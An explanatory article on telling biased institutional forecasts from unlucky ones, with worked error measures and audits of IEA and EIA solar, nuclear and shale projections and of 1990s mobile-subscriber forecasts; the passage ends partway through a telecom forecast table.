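# Systematic bias in institutional forecasts of fast-improving technologies

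## How a biased forecast is told from an unlucky one

Systematic bias in institutional forecasts is an official body's tendency to miss repeatedly in the same direction. It matters most where a technology improves fast. Energy agencies publish yearly outlooks for fuels and power plants, telecom regulators estimate how many people will buy phones and how much data they will use, and research planners budget around the future price of sequencing a genome. Some of these bodies underestimated how fast costs would fall or markets would grow in many successive editions, with solar power the best-known case, while others expected progress or demand that never came.

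One large miss is weak evidence of bias, because every forecaster misses sometimes. Errors show systematic bias when they fall in the same direction across editions more often than chance and overlapping data would explain. Judging this requires knowing what the institution originally claimed and how many of its misses are independent.

### Forecasts, projections and targets

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, with or without a probability. A projection is what a model yields under stated assumptions, which its author may not expect to hold. A target is a level an organisation has committed to reaching. Many organisations reissue their figures on a schedule, and each dated edition is called a vintage, such as the 2010 vintage of an annual outlook.

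Suppose a document puts global capacity of some technology at 50 gigawatts in 2030, and actual capacity turns out to be 100. If the document's figure was a forecast, it was wrong. If it was a projection that assumed a subsidy would end in 2025, and the subsidy continued, the outcome does not show whether the model was good. If it was a target, the organisation beat it, but the target does not show what anyone expected.

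The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Its *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that none of the outlook's scenarios is a forecast. Two of them explore where policy leads. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law and assumes that constraints such as weak grids and scarce finance slow new technologies, so it tends to show slower adoption than recent years have seen. The Stated Policies Scenario adds plans that governments have announced and backed with firm policy. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario instead works backwards from a limit of 1.5°C of warming, as Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article that lists all three among the main scenarios of the 2026 outlook. A gap between the net-zero pathway and real emissions therefore reflects what governments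 and companies did rather than how well the agency predicts.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, similarly describes the projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook* as what could happen under specific assumptions (*Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025*, 2026). They assume, for example, that current laws stay in place and tax credits expire on schedule. Congress extended the credits for wind and solar several times, which made the projections for renewables too low. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario, by contrast, assumes that measures continue past their end dates but are not strengthened.

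Calling a figure a projection excuses only some of its error. Modellers can assume by convention that a tax credit will expire, but they have to judge the future price of a turbine or a drilling rig, and no convention obliges them to judge it high or low. EIA wrote in its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) that its main cases will tend to show statistical bias "as a feature of the case design" where technology costs or policies change radically. That is a fair explanation of the errors from policy changes, but a much less convincing one of the errors in cost. Readers also blur the distinction between projections and forecasts. For example, the National Center for Energy Analytics' *the return of realism in global oil forecasts*, a critique of the IEA, calls the agency's scenarios "forecasts" throughout its opening letter. A fair audit of a projection has to separate the error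 that came from a failed condition from the error that came from poor judgement about the technology.

### How costs fall and use spreads

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law is looser and covers far more: a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. In symbols,

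p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

where p(0) is the starting cost, t is the number of years and μ is the yearly rate of change, negative if the technology is improving. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated μ for 66 technologies. Their figure is −0.02 for milk in the United States, −0.10 for solar modules, −0.50 for transistors and −0.84 for DNA sequencing, which correspond to yearly falls of about 2%, 10%, 39% and 57%.

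Wright's law, also called the experience curve, replaces the calendar with experience. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of aircraft fell by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, that is, of all the units ever made. The formula is

cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−b)

and the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, fitted this curve to more than 4,400 rocket launches and found that b was about 0.34, which gives a learning rate of roughly 21%. The rate is not a constant of nature, though. When they split the data at the end of the Cold War, they found 17% per doubling before it and about 44% after.

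Moore's law and Wright's law often give similar forecasts. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year, which is Moore's law. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, examined 62 technologies and found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so past data barely distinguish the two laws. Their forecasts diverge when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the cost of solar electricity in 2050 at about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and at 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's law with plausible limits on deployment. They regard the choice between the laws as an open question. The direction of causation is also in doubt, because higher production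 can lower prices but lower prices can also raise production, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) point out in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

Adoption follows a different shape from cost, because a market has a limit. The usual description is an S-shaped logistic curve, which *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) gives as

n(t) = L / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

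Here L is the ceiling, a is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The curve is almost exactly exponential when adoption is far below the ceiling. The invented figures below start from one user and use the same growth rate, a = 0.4, with different ceilings.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
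| 10 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 15 | 80 | 288 | 403 |

At year five, a small error in the count would hide the difference, but by year fifteen the answers differ by a factor of five. Early data may be even less informative than the table suggests, because they come from enthusiasts. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues that if later buyers behave differently, the early data contain no information about the turning point or the ceiling, and fitting a curve to them only produces false certainty.

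A forecaster who extends an exponential trend overshoots once the market saturates, while one who fits an S-curve too soon tends to undershoot because, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. The ceiling becomes clear mainly when adoption is already close to it, which is too late to help the forecaster. For example, a logistic fit to household solar installations in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) puts the limit at 118,600 systems, only 6% above the 112,086 already in place.

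### Measuring a miss

Suppose a hypothetical technology costs 100. An agency forecasts that the cost will fall 5% a year, but it actually falls 20% a year. After five years, the forecast cost is 77 and the actual cost is 33. The forecast is too high by a factor of 2.4.

The log error is the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value, here 0.86. Zero means a perfect forecast, and a negative value means the forecast was too low. An agency that underestimates progress has positive log errors for cost and negative ones for sales. Farmer and Lafond subtract the forecast from the outcome, so their signs are reversed.

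Logarithms suit quantities that grow or shrink by percentages because they turn repeated multiplication into addition. In the example, each year adds 0.17 to the log error, so it reaches 1.72 after ten years and 3.44 after twenty. The plain difference between the forecast and the actual cost is 45 after five years, 49 after ten and only 35 after twenty, when the forecast is 36 and the actual cost is just over 1. By this measure the forecast improves between years ten and twenty, even though by year twenty it is 31 times the actual cost.

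Percentage errors also make overestimates look larger than equivalent underestimates. A forecast of double the actual value is 100% too high, while a forecast of half is only 50% too low. A forecaster who makes one error of each kind has an average percentage error of +25% and looks biased. The natural log errors are +0.69 and −0.69, which cancel. EIA uses log errors for the spread of its price projections for a related reason, which is that the distribution of price errors is lopsided.

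### Ten misses may be only two or three

*Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) defines bias as the expected value of the forecast error and tests for it separately at each horizon (the time between the forecast and the date it concerns). Bias is hard to establish because there are few independent observations. If ten independent errors were each as likely to be high as low, all ten would share a sign only once in 512 tries. But the errors in ten vintages of an annual outlook are far from independent, so a shared sign is weaker evidence of bias.

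Suppose an agency issues a five-year forecast every year from 2001 to 2010. The 2001 forecast covers the years to 2006 and the 2002 forecast the years to 2007, so a surprise in any of the four years they share affects both. Two errors are safely independent only when the periods from forecast date to target date do not overlap, a condition that *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) sets out for economic forecasts. If yearly surprises are independent and equally large, the errors of consecutive forecasts here have a correlation of 0.8 and will have the same sign about 80% of the time by chance alone. For estimating the average error, the ten forecasts provide about as much information as 2.4 independent ones.

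A common approximation for the effective number of observations is N(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between neighbouring errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) applies it to 61 weather forecasts with an r of 0.08 and gets an effective number of about 52. The same formula would reduce the ten technology vintages to 1.1. That figure is too low, because the formula assumes the correlation continues beyond the five years of overlap, but the effective number is still less than ten.

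Bias is also harder to tell from bad luck when a single shock makes many successive forecasts wrong. In every outlook from 1998 to 2018, the EIA reference case showed the United States as a net importer of petroleum through 2020. The country became a net exporter in late 2019. All 21 outlooks were wrong about the same development, the boom in shale oil. Forecasters could hardly have foreseen it when they made the early outlooks, but output was climbing fast by the early 2010s, so the later errors are harder to attribute to bad luck.

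Errors in different quantities within the same outlook are also related. Power from all sources has to add up to demand, so a projection with too much coal usually has too little of something else. EIA's projections overestimated coal-fired generation 98% of the time and gas-fired generation 8% of the time, but these are not two separate findings.

### Choosing the failures after the event

People remember spectacular misses, and a collection of them will look biased even if the forecasters were not. If an unbiased forecaster covers 20 unrelated technologies, and the log errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest overestimate of cost will be about 0.93 on average, a factor of 2.5. That is larger than the invented agency's error of 0.86, but picking out that one case afterwards would provide no evidence of bias.

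A fair test for bias scores the whole record, or a sample chosen without regard to the errors. In its 2022 review, EIA found that it had overestimated 20 of 31 measures more often than it underestimated them, but said that only formal tests could confirm a bias. Someone who knew only the agency's low figures for wind and solar would not have guessed this. Overoptimism about technology is also easy to overlook. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of U.S. nuclear power costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, a log error of about −1.1.

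Researchers who test forecasting rules also risk choosing technologies by their results. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the full series showed no statistically significant improvement. That is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but a planner at the start of those series could not have known which 13 to leave out. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data. This avoids choosing technologies by how much they improved, but products that failed early rarely have ten years of data.

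### Three tests

The clearest sign of bias is that forecasts issued at different times miss in the same direction at a given horizon, more often than chance would produce even after allowing for the overlap in the periods they cover. This test needs a long record, and it can miss bias that changes direction. If an institution forecasts too low in booms and too high in slumps, its errors may average out to zero.

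A stronger sign of bias is failure to learn from earlier misses. Even the best possible five-year forecasts will have correlated errors if they are made up to four years apart, because the later forecaster has not yet seen how the earlier forecast turned out. Errors should be uncorrelated when the forecasts are made five or more years apart, a standard result that *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) restates for forecasts of any length. The invented agency repeats its error even after seeing in year five that the cost is 33. It starts its new forecast from there but again assumes a fall of 5% a year. Its forecast for year ten is 25, while the actual cost is 11. The log error is again 0.86 because the agency corrected the level but kept the mistaken rate.

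The third test is whether a simple benchmark available at the time would have beaten the forecast. Farmer and Lafond offer a suitable one, which starts from the latest cost and extends the average yearly change in its logarithm over the past few years. It needs only two past prices. If the invented technology's cost had already been falling by 20% a year when the agency wrote, the benchmark gives 33 and the agency's 77 looks like poor judgement. If the cost had been falling by 5% a year and the decline then sped up without warning, the benchmark also gives 77, and the agency was unlucky, as was everyone else who relied on the trend.

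The benchmark must be a rule that a forecaster could have chosen at the time, because a critic who picks the rule, or the number of past years it uses, after seeing the outcome can beat almost any forecaster. Wright's law needs particular caution as a benchmark, because when Lafond and colleagues tested it, they supplied the true figures for later production, which no agency would have had. The usual method for comparing two sets of forecasts is the Diebold–Mariano test, but *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that it can be badly wrong when the difference in the forecasts' losses is strongly correlated over time, as it may be when one set comes from a naive benchmark.

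Evidence for these tests comes from several kinds of work. An audit compares past forecasts with outcomes and can establish the size and direction of the errors, but seldom their cause. A backtest makes forecasts using only the data available at a past date and compares them with what followed, which shows how well a simple rule could have done. Inspecting a model may reveal an assumption that forces its forecasts up or down. Surveys and laboratory experiments show how people judge rapid growth, though not in the setting where agencies produce their forecasts. Studies of incentives examine what a forecaster stands to lose by erring in each direction. Researchers can apply the same tests to forecasts of artificial intelligence by governments, companies and expert panels, though they have a shorter record to work with.

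## Audits of energy agencies' outlooks

The best-known audit of an energy agency is a graph by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. It compares the solar capacity the world added each year with the additions projected in successive editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*. Actual additions rise steeply, while most of the projections stay roughly flat from their starting points. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), Hoekstra concluded that every outlook since 2002 had assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract".

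This describes yearly installations, not total capacity, which still grows in a straight line when installations stay flat. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey points out that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then projected much the same flat path. The invented agency in the previous section made the same mistake when it corrected the level of its forecast but kept the wrong rate.

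### Four editions in numbers

The table gives solar projections from four editions. The 2010 figure comes from the broadcaster DW, the 2014 figure from PV Tech's *Solar and wind to help renewables to world energy top slot*, the 2015 figure from Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* and the 2018 figure from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*. The outcomes for 2017 come from DW and the IEA. The 2024 figure comes from a pv magazine article by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland.

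| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 85 GW of total capacity by 2017 | About 400 GW |
| 2014 | 930 GW of total capacity by 2040 | 400 GW by 2017, and another 593 GW in 2024 alone |
| 2015 | Average additions of 34.4 GW a year | 97 GW added in 2017 |
| 2018 | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 593 GW added in 2024 |

Only the first projection has reached its target date, and it was too low by a factor of 4.7, a log error of −1.55. The others run to 2035 or later. The world has already passed the 2014 figure, and the 2015 and 2018 figures will be far too low unless the industry collapses.

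The four misses in these rows all stem from a single boom, so they are not independent. But the 2010 and 2018 editions are far enough apart to give some evidence about whether the forecasters learned from earlier errors. The 2010 edition projected that the world would add less than 10 GW a year, and the actual figure for 2017 was about ten times that. The 2018 forecasters could see this and still projected a decline in yearly additions. By 2024, yearly additions were six times the 2017 level.

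Even a projection of rapid growth could turn out far too low. The 2011 edition projected that solar output would grow by 15% a year, from 20 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2009 to 740 TWh in 2035, according to pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011). Baumgärtner and Farmer put the average yearly yield of solar plants in 2022 at about 1.2 megawatt-hours per kilowatt. At that yield, the panels installed in 2024 alone would generate about 710 TWh a year.

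In 2025, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer published a broader audit, *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, covering all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022. They found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of renewable power, especially solar, were far too low. Total demand is easier to project because cars, boilers and factories last for years, which keeps it close to its recent level, so a small error is weak evidence of skill. The contrast does show that the IEA was not simply pessimistic about energy growth in general.

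Many of these auditors favour renewable energy. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer work in a group that models energy systems run entirely on renewables, and pv magazine is a solar trade publication. The Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewables, pointed out in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* that the 2015 outlook kept yearly additions below their 2013 level until at least 2035. Anyone can check such figures against the published outlooks, so the auditors' sympathies do little to weaken them. Those sympathies matter more when a claim cannot yet be checked against outcomes, as when Lopez and his co-authors criticise the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario for having only 15.5 terawatts of solar in 2050, compared with 63.4 in LUT's own model. As for motive, Hoekstra said in comments reported by Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* that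 he did not think the established energy industry had manipulated the projections.

### Projections of cost

Projections of solar costs show how modellers judged the technology more directly than projections of capacity, which can fail because governments or buyers behave unexpectedly. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy and climate to build long-term scenarios. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year.

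A system that cost 100 in 2010 would cost 77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but 20 at the actual rate. The average projection was 3.9 times the actual cost, a log error of 1.36. Even a fall of 6% a year would have left the cost at 54, or 2.7 times the actual cost.

The evidence is weaker than the figure of 2,905 makes it look, because all the projections cover the same decade and the same technology, and the nine teams were taking part in one joint project. If solar costs had fallen unusually fast by luck, every projection would have missed together. However, the modellers can be faulted for starting their scenarios from 2010, since they reported the results in 2014, when several years of the decline were already visible.

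Way and colleagues add that projections by the IEA and by integrated assessment models have been better for mature technologies such as fossil fuels. These forecasts are also easier in one respect, because coal, oil and gas cost about as much now, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago. A modeller who assumes no long-term trend will therefore be roughly right over several decades, though the forecast for any one year may be far off.

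In a second review, covering more recent work, Hadi Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues compared 40 studies and 150 scenarios with market prices (*Are we too pessimistic?*, Applied Energy, 2025). They report in pv magazine (*The future arrived early*) that most of the studies put the cost of large solar plants at 160 to 630 dollars per kilowatt in 2050, while the global average is already around 500 dollars. Batteries already cost less than most projections for 2030. They also found that wind projections often underestimated how steeply costs would fall.

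The solar comparison is less damning than the article's title suggests. Today's cost of 500 dollars is inside the projected range, and the lowest projections still require costs to fall by two-thirds. The highest projections were clearly too high, but nobody can yet say whether the lowest are too high, too low or about right. The cost review is not fully independent of the LUT audit of the IEA's outlooks, since Keiner and Breyer co-wrote both. The review's clearest sign of past pessimism is that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory cut its own projection of solar costs in 2050 by more than half between its 2015 and 2024 editions.

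### The American record

The EIA audits its own forecasts, so there is no worry that critics picked only the failures. *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021* compares the main case of each *Annual Energy Outlook* (AEO) with actual results on dozens of measures. The records for power generation begin with the 2007 edition, and the others begin with the 1994 edition.

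| Measure | Average error, ignoring direction | Share of projections too high |
|---|---|---|
| Solar generation | 46% | 20% |
| Wind generation | 29% | 16% |
| Coal-fired generation | 49% | 98% |
| Nuclear generation | 4% | 63% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 46% | 33% |
| Price of gas for power plants | 47% | 58% |
| Price of coal for power plants | 21% | 42% |
| Total energy use | 9% | 81% |
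| Electricity sales | 7% | 71% |

The errors for solar and for gas prices were about equally large, but the gas price errors were split fairly evenly, with 58% of the projections too high. That looks like the ordinary difficulty of predicting a volatile market. The errors for total energy use were small but mostly in the same direction, a bias that the size of the errors alone would not reveal.

The direction of the fuel-price errors also depends on the period. In its latest review, covering editions since 2005, EIA found that gas and coal prices had generally been lower than projected. Over the longer record, coal prices were more often higher than projected. The solar errors, by contrast, kept the same direction, and the percentages understate some of them. The 2007 edition projected 3.5 TWh of solar generation in 2021, and the actual figure was 163.7 TWh. This counts as a 98% error, although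 the outcome was 47 times the projection.

The detailed tables in EIA's 2022 review show that the 2007 to 2017 editions of its outlook made 88 solar projections for three or more years after their starting year, and all were too low. These projections overlap heavily, so a fairer test takes editions five years apart and checks each one's projection for five years after its starting year.

| Quantity | 2007 edition, for 2011 | 2012 edition, for 2016 | 2017 edition, for 2021 |
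|---|---|---|---|
| Solar generation | −54% | −57% | −38% |
| Wind generation | −59% | −32% | 0% |
| Coal-fired generation | +26% | +28% | +49% |
| Gas-fired generation | −10% | −19% | −24% |
| Electricity sales | +7% | 0% | +1% |

Three errors would share a sign by chance one time in four, so their shared sign is weak evidence of bias. Their sizes are more informative. The agency's 2012 solar projection was off by as much as its 2007 one, and its 2017 projection was still off by more than a third. Over the same period, its error for wind disappeared while its error for coal grew. The 2017 edition overestimated coal-fired generation in 2021 by 444 TWh and underestimated solar generation by only 62 TWh.

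Judging roughly from the tables, the assumed expiry of tax credits explains only part of EIA's low figures for renewables. Under the law at the time, the main federal credit for solar was due to shrink or lapse after 2016, and in every edition from 2009 to 2014 projected solar generation rises until 2016 and then barely grows. In the 2010 edition it goes from 18.0 TWh in 2016 to 18.7 TWh in 2021. The expiry accounts for much of that plateau, but it cannot explain why the same edition projected only 15.3 TWh for 2015, when the credit was still in force and actual generation was 39.0 TWh. Some of that gap may reflect new state policies, but EIA also cites the rapid fall in solar costs.

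EIA also underestimated shale oil and gas, which makes it harder to blame its underestimates of solar power on a prejudice against renewables. Drillers cut costs and raised output by boring longer horizontal wells and fracturing the rock more effectively. Even EIA's High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumed larger resources and faster technical progress, had too little growth in oil production, and in some years actual gas production exceeded that case too. As both shale and solar power grew, coal lost more ground than EIA had projected.

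### "Not a forecast"

The agencies' main defence is that critics judge scenarios as if they were forecasts. In pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), Hoekstra recounts the IEA's reply that its outlook gives a scenario in which governments add no new policies, and that the agency is not responsible if everyone treats it as a prediction.

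People do treat the agency's scenarios as forecasts. The trade press reported the 2011 scenario as a forecast, and 24/7 Wall St. called the agency's figures predictions. The University of Technology Sydney, where Sven Teske has reviewed two decades of the outlooks, says governments and companies often use them to make decisions. A correctly labelled projection can still mislead readers who use it as a forecast. But the label would be a fair excuse for the modellers if the policy assumption explained the errors.

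In 2011, the IEA's central scenario, then called the New Policies Scenario, assumed that governments would carry out all their announced policies in full and on time. In the 2016 edition, the IEA made countries' pledges under the Paris climate agreement central to the scenario. Solar still grew more than the scenario projected.

Weak policy assumptions do not fully explain the errors, because scenarios that assumed stronger policy than governments adopted also projected too little solar. Koomey found that in the 2017 and 2018 outlooks, the most ambitious scenario, the Sustainable Development Scenario, had about twice the central scenario's yearly additions by 2040. Since the central scenario stayed near 100 GW a year, the ambitious one reached roughly 200 GW, about a third of what the world installed in 2024. In the 2022 net-zero scenario, additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040, only 11%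 above the 2024 figure. Way and colleagues found that past projections of the cost of solar electricity were consistently too high, even in the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policy and the fastest technical progress.

The IEA also publishes five-year outlooks for renewables that it calls forecasts, so it cannot defend their errors by saying they were not forecasts. In its *Medium-Term Renewable Energy Market Report 2014*, the agency expected yearly additions of renewable capacity to level off through 2020. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* (2016) found that these reports had consistently been too low, typically showing growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady. From 2015 the agency added an "accelerated" case in which governments remove obstacles, and Evans reports that this raised growth by 30% in the 2017 edition. The IEA kept raising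 its main forecast as well. Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*, reported that it had raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by another 25% in six months, after the world added 280 GW of renewable capacity in 2020, 45% more than in 2019.

The IEA made a better argument in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, published soon after the 2018 outlook. China had accounted for 75% of the growth in solar installations over the five years to 2017, and it had raised its target for 2020 from 1.8 GW, set in 2008, to 105 GW. A scenario based on policies announced by 2010 could not have included the higher target. The agency also warned that low costs do not guarantee growth. Wind power was getting cheaper, yet yearly additions had fallen from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017. Solar panels also all produce at midday, so each additional one earns less as their number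 grows.

Policy and cost are not separate, which weakens this argument. The IEA itself described a "virtuous cycle" in China between public support and falling costs. A government can afford a much larger target when panels are cheap, so a modeller who underestimates the fall in cost will also underestimate future policy. The flat path was also odd given the cost reductions it implied. Koomey notes that solar costs had historically fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. Adding 100 GW a year for two decades to the 400 GW that existed in 2017 would have meant about 2.6 doublings, enough to cut costs roughly in half. It is hard to see why buyers would then purchase no more panels each year than before.

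In the same article, the IEA tried to show that exponential growth was implausible. It calculated that if yearly additions kept growing by 27%, their average rate over the previous five years, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. At that rate, additions in 2024 would have been about 517 GW. The actual figure was 593 GW according to Lopez and his co-authors, or about 540 GW by the IEA's count for the power sector. For seven years, then, the trend the agency rejected was far more accurate than its scenarios. That may not last much longer, because the IEA now expects additions of just under 700 GW in 2030, a third of what the trend gives. If that forecast is right, the agency had good reason to doubt exponential growth but applied that doubt many years too early.

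### Overestimates

The IEA also overestimated several technologies. The 2010 outlook projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017, over 110 GW more than DW counted at the time. This was about 30% too high, a much smaller relative error than the one for solar, which was too low by a factor of 4.7. But the nuclear error was larger in terms of electricity. A reactor that runs 80% of the time generates about 7 megawatt-hours a year for each kilowatt of capacity, nearly six times as much as an average solar plant. The missing reactors would have produced about 770 TWh a year, twice as much as the 315 GW of solar that the outlook failed to anticipate. Some of the error was bad luck, because the outlook appeared a few months before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, after which Japan shut down its reactors and Germany sped up the closure of its own.

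Teske's review of the outlooks from 2000 to 2020 suggests that luck does not fully explain the errors. He found that the IEA had repeatedly overestimated the future role of nuclear power, fossil fuels, and carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and buries it. He sees a consistent bias towards futures that disturb the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. The errors fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if modellers had simply expected the energy system to change slowly, which would also have led them to forecast too much coal and too little solar. Neither explanation easily accounts for the optimism about carbon capture, itself a new industry that had to grow quickly to meet the forecasts. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of carbon capture have not declined in 50 years of commercial use, and the costs of nuclear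 power have risen in some cases.

The IEA also overestimated the growth of solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to concentrate sunlight and generate electricity from the heat. In a roadmap of 2009–10, the agency expected 147 GW of them by 2020. By 2014 the world had 4 GW, and the agency pushed the milestone back by seven to ten years, as Evans reported. A roadmap is closer to a target than to a forecast, so this is weaker evidence than a miss in the five-year reports. Still, the agency was far too hopeful about solar thermal plants while it was far too cautious about solar panels. Part of the reason may be that panels are mass-produced, while a solar thermal plant is a large construction project.

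It is too early to score hydrogen projections. The 2022 net-zero scenario relies on about 12,000 TWh of hydrogen, but that figure is part of a pathway to 2050.

Enthusiasts outside the agencies made the opposite mistake about renewables as a whole. *Missing the Mark on Renewables* (2021), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that the keenest backers of wind and solar in past decades expected the energy system to change much faster than it did. By contrast, EIA's outlooks from 1979 to 2015 projected that renewables would supply 8.1% to 15.6% of US electricity in 2020. By EIA's figures, hydropower, wind and solar together came to about a fifth of electricity sales that year.

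EIA's wind projections have been low overall, but its 2010 outlook projected too much wind generation for every year from 2010 to 2015, by as much as 26% in 2012, and too little from 2016 on. An audit that ended in 2013 would have found that outlook too optimistic.

### Recent accuracy

EIA's solar projections have improved. The agency reviewed its wind and solar work in 2016, partly in response to critics, and has made significant changes to its model's inputs since 2015. The 2015 edition's projection for 2021 was 68% too low, and the 2016 edition's was 30% too low. The fourteen projections for years up to 2021 in the 2018 to 2021 editions ranged from 5% too low to 11% too high, and ten were too high. But these projections extended at most four years ahead, and the large errors in earlier editions took longer to build up.

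The IEA's long run of upward revisions has ended for now. In October 2025 the agency cut its forecast for renewable capacity growth between 2025 and 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*. Solar accounted for more than 70% of the cut. The agency lowered its solar forecast for the United States by 140 GW, citing restrictions on foreign suppliers, suspended permits on federal land and the end of household tax credits. It lowered its forecast for China by 129 GW and raised those for India, the Middle East and parts of Europe. It now expects the world to add about 3.6 TW of solar over the period, with yearly additions starting near 600 GW in 2025, dipping slightly until 2028 and reaching almost 700 GW in 2030.

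The cut shows that the agency will revise solar downwards when policy turns against it, but whether the earlier forecast was too high will not be known for years. As in earlier outlooks, growth pauses almost as soon as the forecast begins. In the Current Policies Scenario of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* for 2025, solar additions in the power sector stay at about 540 GW a year until 2035. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030 and think 3,000 GW a year is possible during the 2030s.

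The newest comparison of costs, by Baumgärtner and Farmer in November 2026, covers about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models and the pair's own statistical forecast for 2040. The scenarios agree well with the forecast for wind, with 38% above its middle value. For solar, 85% are above the middle value and the rest are only slightly below it. Some scenarios have less solar capacity in 2040 than the world operates today.

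This comparison is between two sets of expectations, so it cannot show which is right. The agreement on wind depends on the paper's expectation that the cost of installing turbines, which has not fallen in almost three decades, will stay level. If installers reduce that cost, the forecast and most of the scenarios will both be too high. The solar result is more useful because the paper identifies the source of the gap. Many of the scenarios began with a present-day cost that was already out of date, and correcting it closed most of the gap. This fault is milder than the one in the projections for 2010 to 2020, where the modelled costs also fell far too slowly.

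## Audits of telecom forecasts: too few subscribers, then too much data

Energy agencies underestimated solar power for two decades, but the errors in telecom forecasts changed direction. In the 1980s and 1990s, forecasters expected far too few people to buy mobile phones. Later forecasts of mobile data, and of the radio frequencies needed to carry it, were often too high.

The IEA and EIA run their own models, while telecom regulators have often relied on forecasts from consultants and equipment makers. An audit therefore has to separate the forecasts a regulator made from those it adopted.

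### Too few subscribers

*Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996) compared forecasts carried by the trade press in 1991 and 1992 with later subscriber numbers. Tim Kelly was head of operations analysis at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

| Forecast from 1991–92 | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million European users of GSM, the new digital standard, by 1995 | BIS Strategic Decisions | Over 7 million by mid-1995 |
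| 11.5 million European mobile subscribers by 2000 | EMCI | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
| 16 million European mobile subscribers by 2000 | ETCO | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
| 20 million European mobile subscribers by 2000 | PA Consulting | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
| 100 million subscribers worldwide by 2000 | Motorola | Probably over 75 million by the end of 1995 |
| Growth of 15% a year | Economic Services | 48.8% a year from 1991 to 1995 |

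Europe had passed two of the three forecasts for 2000 about five years early and had almost reached the third. Only the GSM forecast had reached its target date, and it was too low by a factor of at least 3.7, a log error of −1.3.

None of these forecasts came from a regulator. Kelly also chose them as examples of failure, and they all missed the same boom.

Kelly's second list is a better test. It gives five 1995 forecasts of the number of subscribers worldwide in 2000, including one by the ITU. Kelly published the list in March 1996, so hindsight could not have influenced the selection, and the forecasters had already seen the earlier forecasts fail. The ITU later put the actual total for 2000 at about 738 million.

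| Forecaster | Forecast for 2000 | Growth implied, per year | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 million | 24.0% | −1.31 |
| MTA-EMCI | 246 million | 28.3% | −1.10 |
| ITU | 260 million | 29.5% | −1.04 |
| AT&T | 300 million | 32.7% | −0.90 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 36.1% | −0.75 |

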